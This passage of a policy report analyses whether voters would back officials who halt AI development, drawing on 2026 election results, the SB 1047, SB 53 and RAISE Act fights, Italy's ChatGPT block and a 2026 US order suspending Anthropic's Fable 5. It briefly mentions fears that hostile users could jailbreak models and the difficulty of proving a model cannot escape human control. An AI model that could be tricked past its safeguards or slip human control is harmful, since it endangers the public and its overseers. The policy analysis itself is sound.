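| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | About $270,000 | Won, 50.3–43.7 |
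| Alabama, 2nd District | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First | $960,000 | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First | $600,000 against his opponent | Won |

One of Leading the Future's four candidates won, as did two of Public First's four. The results split much more clearly by party, with both Democrats winning and five of the six Republicans losing. In the Florida race, where the networks opposed each other, the industry-backed Democrat beat the Republican backed by the pro-safeguards network.

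Democrats did well almost everywhere that night. They won control of Congress and had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures by the afternoon of 5 November, Bonatesta reports. Voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned about the economy and preferred Democrats on nearly every issue (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). The Democrats' broad advantage is enough to explain most of the results in the table without any effect from AI.

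The Cygnal figure supports the same conclusion. If AI had moved 1% of voters from the loser to the winner, the margin would have changed by 2 points. The closest race in the table with a reported margin was North Carolina's, at 3.3 points. AI could have decided one of these races only if it mattered much more there than nationally.

Anger over data centers may have helped Democrats win in places with large ones. Chow (2026) credits it with helping them in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and some results fit that explanation. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews attacked Graham as "Data Center Darline" and won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers ended long periods of Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

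In Ohio's Senate race, exit polling by CBS News (2026) found that opponents of local data centers voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown. But so did younger voters, independents and people who thought the economy was bad. Many opponents of data centers may have belonged to those groups and voted for Brown for other reasons. A better test would compare the shift toward Democrats in places with a disputed data center to the shift in similar places without one. If Persily is right that Republican areas restricted data centers about as readily as Democratic ones, many people must have voted against a data center and for a Republican on the same day.

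The results are better evidence that supporting strict AI rules does not ruin a candidate's chances. Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, named AI as the most important issue before the vote, and won a competitive Senate race in Michigan. He linked AI to jobs and affordability, so his voters may have cared more about those than about superintelligence. In Utah, the White House had pressed Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill. He refused, criticized AI money in his campaign and won a contest for the state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). These wins could somewhat reassure an official considering a halt, but neither man had done anything that cost people their jobs.

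### Politicians who changed position

Public opinion can change officials' positions before an election as well as its result. Two governors grew more skeptical of data centers before the vote. Greg Abbott of Texas lost and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania won, so moving toward the public did not by itself determine whether a governor won. Abbott's opponent had taken a tougher position than he had, so voters who cared about data centers had little reason to reward him for a late change.

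Local officials are under more direct pressure. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, notes that disputes over data centers have led to recall elections, in which voters can remove an official before the term ends. Those elections concern officials who welcomed a project, whereas an official who ordered a halt would fear a campaign by people who had lost something because of the order.

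These changes are fairly good evidence that officials pay attention when residents are angry and the decision is local, but weak evidence about a halt, because voters would lose more from a halt than from a canceled data center.

### California's SB 1047

The first big legislative fight over the most capable models took place in California in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and to keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The attorney general could have sued developers whose violations threatened public safety and asked a court to order them to stop. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor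 Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Polls on the bill had conflicting results. In three surveys of Californians that summer, the AI Policy Institute found 59%, 65% and 70% in favor. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favor and 46% against. The chamber's question included statements that the bill would create a new agency to decide how AI models could be developed, that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not obeying "state bureaucrats", and that jobs could leave California.

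Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so both sides were largely measuring reactions to their own descriptions of it. The chamber's 28% is less than half the support found in polls that described the bill more favorably. It may be a decent indication of support for a halt after people have heard only the opponents' case, but it is useless as an estimate of what Californians thought in 2024.

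In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Other explanations are plausible. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. California also depends heavily on the technology industry for jobs and tax revenue, so Newsom had reason to worry about investment even without the lobbying. And if few voters were following the bill, vetoing it carried little political risk.

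Newsom's signing of another Wiener bill, SB 53, exactly a year later helps to separate these explanations. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require a developer to hold back a dangerous model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Nothing suggests that public support for regulation had risen sharply in that year, so Newsom probably signed because the terms were milder and the industry opposition was weaker. Public opinion may have helped to get a bill signed, while the companies had more influence over its contents.

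### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from its version.

A poll for the Institute for Family Studies had found voters against the ban by about three to one, so the Senate sided with public opinion. The contrast between the two chambers also fits the idea that the public is more likely to get its way when an issue gets attention. In the House, the ban was a small part of a huge bill, and at least one Republican who voted on it, Marjorie Taylor Greene, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was there. Senators had to vote on the ban alone, after weeks of publicity.

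But senators opposed the ban much less strongly than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Shortly before the vote, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew from a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main supporter. Without her the ban was likely to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Once the outcome was clear, senators had nothing to gain by backing an unpopular provision.

The opposition also included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, who objected to losing authority over AI. Child-safety groups feared losing state protections, and Blackburn wanted to preserve a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations. These motives have little to do with slowing AI. A senator could have voted to keep the state laws while opposing every restriction on training a more powerful model.

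The nearly unanimous vote did not stop the White House from pursuing the same aim through the executive branch. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The state laws that followed

SB 53 became law three months after the Senate vote. New York followed in December 2025, when Gov. Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Bores co-wrote. The act requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

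The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed that prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

In both states, the legislature passed a bill that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, and a governor with broadly favorable polls accepted only disclosure rules. This fits the business-power view, since the companies objected most to the parts the governors rejected. It also fits the safeguards view, since voters who wanted rules got some and had little reason to notice which clause had been removed. Two Democratic governors, both from states with large technology or financial industries, are too few to choose between these explanations.

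The laws could still matter for a future halt, because incident reports would give officials documented warnings that are politically risky to ignore. But neither law lets the state order a halt after it receives a report.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026, which has not become law, goes much further than any state law. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and it would permanently ban superintelligence.

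A Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, reported by Common Dreams, found 68% in favor of the bill and 25% opposed. Support ranged from 63% among Republicans to 72% among Democrats. That 9-point gap is much smaller than the 22-point gap in the AP-NORC poll the same month on whether AI was developing too fast.

The question covered both a temporary pause and a permanent ban, so someone who wanted only the pause could have said yes to the whole package. The poll also doesn't show how many supporters would have preferred safety standards, which easily beat a temporary ban in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. Republican support could fall if opponents presented the bill mainly as Sanders's.

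Sanders and Casar announced the bill about a week before the poll came out, so the poll could not have prompted them to write it. Earlier polls may have encouraged them, but they also had other reasons. Researchers at leading AI firms were warning publicly about extinction. One of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic the day before the poll appeared and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Sanders cited such warnings as evidence that the government had to act.

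The next Congress will be a better test than the current one. Republican control can explain why the bill has not advanced in 2026, but Democrats will decide what comes to a vote from January 2027. If their leaders do not bring it up despite 72% support among their own voters, the most likely explanations will be low salience, industry pressure or doubts about the bill itself. A vote in favor would be less informative than it appears, because members who expect Trump to veto the bill can support it without facing its consequences.

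### Votes to regulate and votes to stop

The table separates decisions about rules from decisions that could stop a company's work.

| Decision | What legislators voted for | Could it stop a firm's work? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety duties for the largest models | Yes, through a court order after a violation | Vetoed |
| Senate vote, July 2025 | Keeping the states' power to regulate AI | No | Passed 99–1 |
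| SB 53, 2025 | Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | No | Law |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Safety duties and a bar on releasing dangerous models | Yes, if the model posed an unreasonable risk | Governor required changes |
| RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 | Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | No | Law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | No vote yet | Yes, across the industry | Not law |

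No legislature appears to have voted to stop a named AI company from training, releasing or running a model. The California and New York legislatures came closest, each voting for a general rule that might later have applied to a company. Such a rule was easier to vote for than a halt because nobody yet knew who would lose from it. Government halts, such as the Trump administration's order against Anthropic in June 2026, have come from the executive branch or regulators.

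Some local voters have come closer than legislators to ordering a halt. In Ashville, Ohio, voters rejected the terms on which the village would negotiate with one developer, EdgeConneX, although the data center had not yet been built.

Legislatures may avoid naming firms partly for legal reasons. The US Constitution forbids Congress to pass a law that punishes a particular person or company without a trial. In 2024, Congress passed a law that named TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, and required a sale. TikTok argued that this was such a punishment, but a federal appeals court disagreed, treating the law as a national security measure. A law that halted a named AI company would need a similar justification, and courts might be more suspicious if the company were American.

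The TikTok law also shows that Congress can threaten a popular product without majority public support. The Senate passed it by 79 to 18 in April 2024, when well under half of American adults supported a ban. Members had heard classified briefings about China and were acting against a foreign owner with few defenders in either party's leadership. Large majorities support AI regulation, but that support has so far led only to laws about publishing safety plans.

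## Two cases of a government taking an AI product offline

Government agencies have forced a leading AI firm to withdraw a product at least twice. Italy's data protection authority did this to OpenAI in 2023, and the US Commerce Department did it to Anthropic in 2026. The officials responsible suffered no visible political damage in either case, but most people lost very little from the withdrawals.

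### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported that ChatGPT had leaked some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details ten days before the order. The authority also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial Intelligence, Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ChatGPT* (2023) adds that the authority complained that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. None of these reasons concerned the dangers of more powerful AI.

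OpenAI could hardly run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it blocked Italian users and promised to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 11 April the Garante set conditions for the company, including explaining how ChatGPT used people's data, letting them object and asking users their age. The Garante gave OpenAI until 30 April to comply, according to its press release *ChatGPT*. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, although the Garante was still waiting for a proper age-verification system.

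Il Foglio (2023) noted that the Garante had similarly blocked TikTok in early 2021 and lifted the block once the company promised stronger age checks. Both companies could make the changes within weeks, but a firm that had to prove its model could not escape human control might need years.

Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini, the best-known political critic of the ChatGPT block, called it disproportionate and feared it would harm Italian businesses. Some commentators welcomed the block, including Razzante (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*. There appears to be no published poll of Italians' views on it. The Italian parliament elects the Garante's four members for a single seven-year term, so they did not have to face voters, and ministers could criticize the decision without having to defend it.

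The best evidence of the harm the block did comes from programmers, because researchers can track their work on the code-sharing site GitHub. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 users in Italy and other European countries. Before the block, Italians released finished software about as often as the others. Their output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block began, then recovered. Use of tools that get around internet blocks rose at the same time. The paper concluded that people quickly found workarounds but lost time setting them up.

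A fall of half is probably an overestimate, since it rests on two days of data. The same economists later studied more than 36,000 users for *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) and found more mixed effects. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the block.

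All these figures may understate how much programmers relied on AI. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout, and some people in Italy kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides a user's location. *Beyond Code* reports that searches for "VPN" rose during the block and then fell back. The people who wanted ChatGPT most could therefore still use it, which probably reduced their anger. A VPN would not have helped them if OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT worldwide.

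### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted organizations Mythos 5, a version without some of the safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company could not easily separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

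The administration said it feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and also a competitor. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a report that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary that his researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information useful for cyberattacks. David Sacks said the White House had first asked Dario Amodei to fix or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined.

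Anthropic answered that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which rival models could find too, and that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law that set out a fair and transparent process.

The government began to relent in late June, when it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic said it would give federal authorities early access to test its future models (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic also added a new safety filter, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026).

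By then the government had also intervened with a second firm. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. This gave investors some reason to expect action against one firm to spread to others.

### Customers, investors and allies

Cybersecurity companies complained the loudest. Some had been using Mythos to find flaws in software before attackers did, and Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organizations earlier that month. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives told the administration its order had taken "the best models away from defenders". A British member of parliament said that dozens of British hospitals and companies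 had lost access overnight.

Most American voters lost nothing from the order, because Fable 5 was only three days old and few people used Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that, among people who had heard of any AI tool, 9% had used Claude in the previous month and 45% had used ChatGPT. If 9% of voters used Claude and 2% of those users (an invented figure) turned against the administration over the order, it would have lost the support of less than 0.2% of voters. An order taking ChatGPT offline, including every older version, would have affected five times as many people and left them without the tool they knew.

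Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so the order could not directly lower the price of a stock in anyone's retirement account. The nearest thing to a share price was a futures contract on a cryptocurrency exchange, which fell by about 4% within minutes but was soon about 1% above its earlier level, according to prices Oninvest reported. In DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), the finance professor Jay Ritter said that a prediction market still put the chance of Anthropic announcing a share sale before November at 85%, barely changed in a week. He thought investors expected the government to lift the restrictions soon, so their calm is weak evidence of how they would react to an open-ended halt.

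Some investors and customers worried about the precedent. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote, in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*. FutureSearch estimated that the order had lowered its pessimistic forecast of Anthropic's market value to about $627 billion. That forecast recovered to about $720 billion after the order ended, and the middle forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion.

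The share sale moved ahead, and Anthropic's full prospectus became public in October. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported the company's warning that government actions could reduce its revenue. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted a further warning that the company's views on safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these documents, so the warnings alone do not show lasting damage. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but the models were back by then and the slowdown could have had many causes.

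Allied governments were angrier than investors. Britain asked for an exemption, and the administration refused. DW reported that President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy American models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on a single supplier.

Cameron Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance appeared in 2013, was perhaps the harshest American critic of the order's diplomatic effects. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) recalled that foreign distrust of American technology had lasted for years after the leaks and predicted similar damage. He urged Congress, which had not voted on the order, to replace improvised decisions with a law. If Kerry is right, American exporters will bear much of the cost, but too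 slowly for most voters to blame whoever signed the order.

### Polls taken during the withdrawal

No published poll appears to have asked Americans whether they approved of the order. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,023 likely voters about export controls on 18 June, while both models were offline, but its *Export Control Toplines* (2026) contains no question about Anthropic. In that survey, 64% prioritized restricting sales of advanced AI chips and technology when national security required it, and 25% prioritized helping American companies sell more.

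Verasight came closer on 18–19 June, when it asked 1,690 adults whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. In that poll, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The other 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, even though a week had passed since one of the most drastic actions any government had taken against an AI firm.

In the same survey, 81% supported letting the federal government stop a company from releasing a model "if it is found to pose a risk". That figure is less useful than it looks because the question had no neutral option and its wording assumed that someone had already established the danger. In June, Anthropic disputed that such a danger had been established.

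The order did not visibly hurt President Trump either. His approval among registered voters rose from 34% on 20 May to 38% on 24 June, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). The rise probably had nothing to do with AI. A deal to end the war with Iran was in the news, and nine in ten respondents to a June poll by YouGov (2026) had heard at least a little about it. The approval polls cannot rule out a small loss of support, but they are reasonable evidence against a large one.

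### The earlier dispute over military use

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader use of Claude or risk losing a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation.

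Polls on this dispute went against the government. Morning Consult ran the first for ITIF, a technology policy think tank partly funded by technology companies. Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for progressive clients, ran the second. The table shows their results, from ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), alongside Verasight's from June.

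| Poll | Question | For the government | For the company | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | Is penalizing Anthropic necessary for security, or overreach? | 29% | 47% | 24% |
| ITIF, 25 February | Use emergency laws to make AI companies comply? | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | Side with Hegseth or with Anthropic? | 31% | 47% | 21% |
| Verasight, 18–19 June | Trust the government or Anthropic to judge the model's safety? | 30% | 14% | 56% |
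| Verasight, 18–19 June | Who should have the final say in safety disputes? | 49% | 15% | 35% |

All three polls involved the same administration and company, but more people sided with the company in the winter and with the government in June. The most natural explanation is that the government's purpose had changed. In the winter, Hegseth wanted Anthropic to remove limits on its AI, whereas in June the Commerce Department said it was acting because the limits were too weak, so each time more people sided with whoever wanted tighter limits.

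Democrats seem to have cared most about the government's purpose. In March they sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 78% to 4%, but in June 53% said the government should generally have the final say over safety, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026). Republicans favored the administration both times, siding with Hegseth by 62% to 14% and trusting the government over Anthropic on safety by 38% to 9%. If an official ordered a halt, the other party's voters would probably consider the official's case if they believed the reason was safety.

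This comparison is limited because the pollsters used different samples and wording. The question about the final say also did not mention Trump or Anthropic, so Democrats may have been thinking of government in general. Many respondents knew little about either dispute. In February, 56% had heard not much or nothing at all about the dispute. A better test would describe one order against one firm and randomly vary the reason given to respondents.

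The public also has to believe the stated reason. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) called the timing of the June order suspicious, because the government had failed to punish Anthropic in the earlier dispute. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by posting that every passing day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. On 19 June, Trump said he did not see Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat*, 2026), but Fable 5 stayed offline for another 12 days. The public would be more likely to believe an official who had never quarreled with the firm and who published the evidence.

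### Why the orders cost officials so little

Both orders came from agencies, so no legislator had to vote for them. The Garante restricted the use of data, and the Commerce Department restricted access by foreigners. Neither agency directly told the company to switch its product off for everyone who lost access, but the companies then disabled the products themselves. This made it easier for officials to present the loss of service as the company's way of complying, and Trump praised Anthropic for responding quickly.

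People also had alternatives. Italians could use Copilot or a VPN, and Anthropic's customers could use its older models or a competitor's. An official could leave people with similar alternatives by halting only a firm's newest model, or only the training of its next one. But an order that narrow might not be enough if the danger came from a model that millions already used.

The short duration of these orders would be the hardest part to copy. ChatGPT was offline in Italy for four weeks and Fable 5 for 19 days, because each firm could offer changes that the government would accept. Neither outage was long enough for layoffs to spread or for a lasting fall in share prices to reach people's savings, so neither case shows whether the public would keep supporting an official through such losses. Support for banning TikTok took about six months to fall by a quarter, so even a majority that shrank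 quickly would probably have outlasted both orders.
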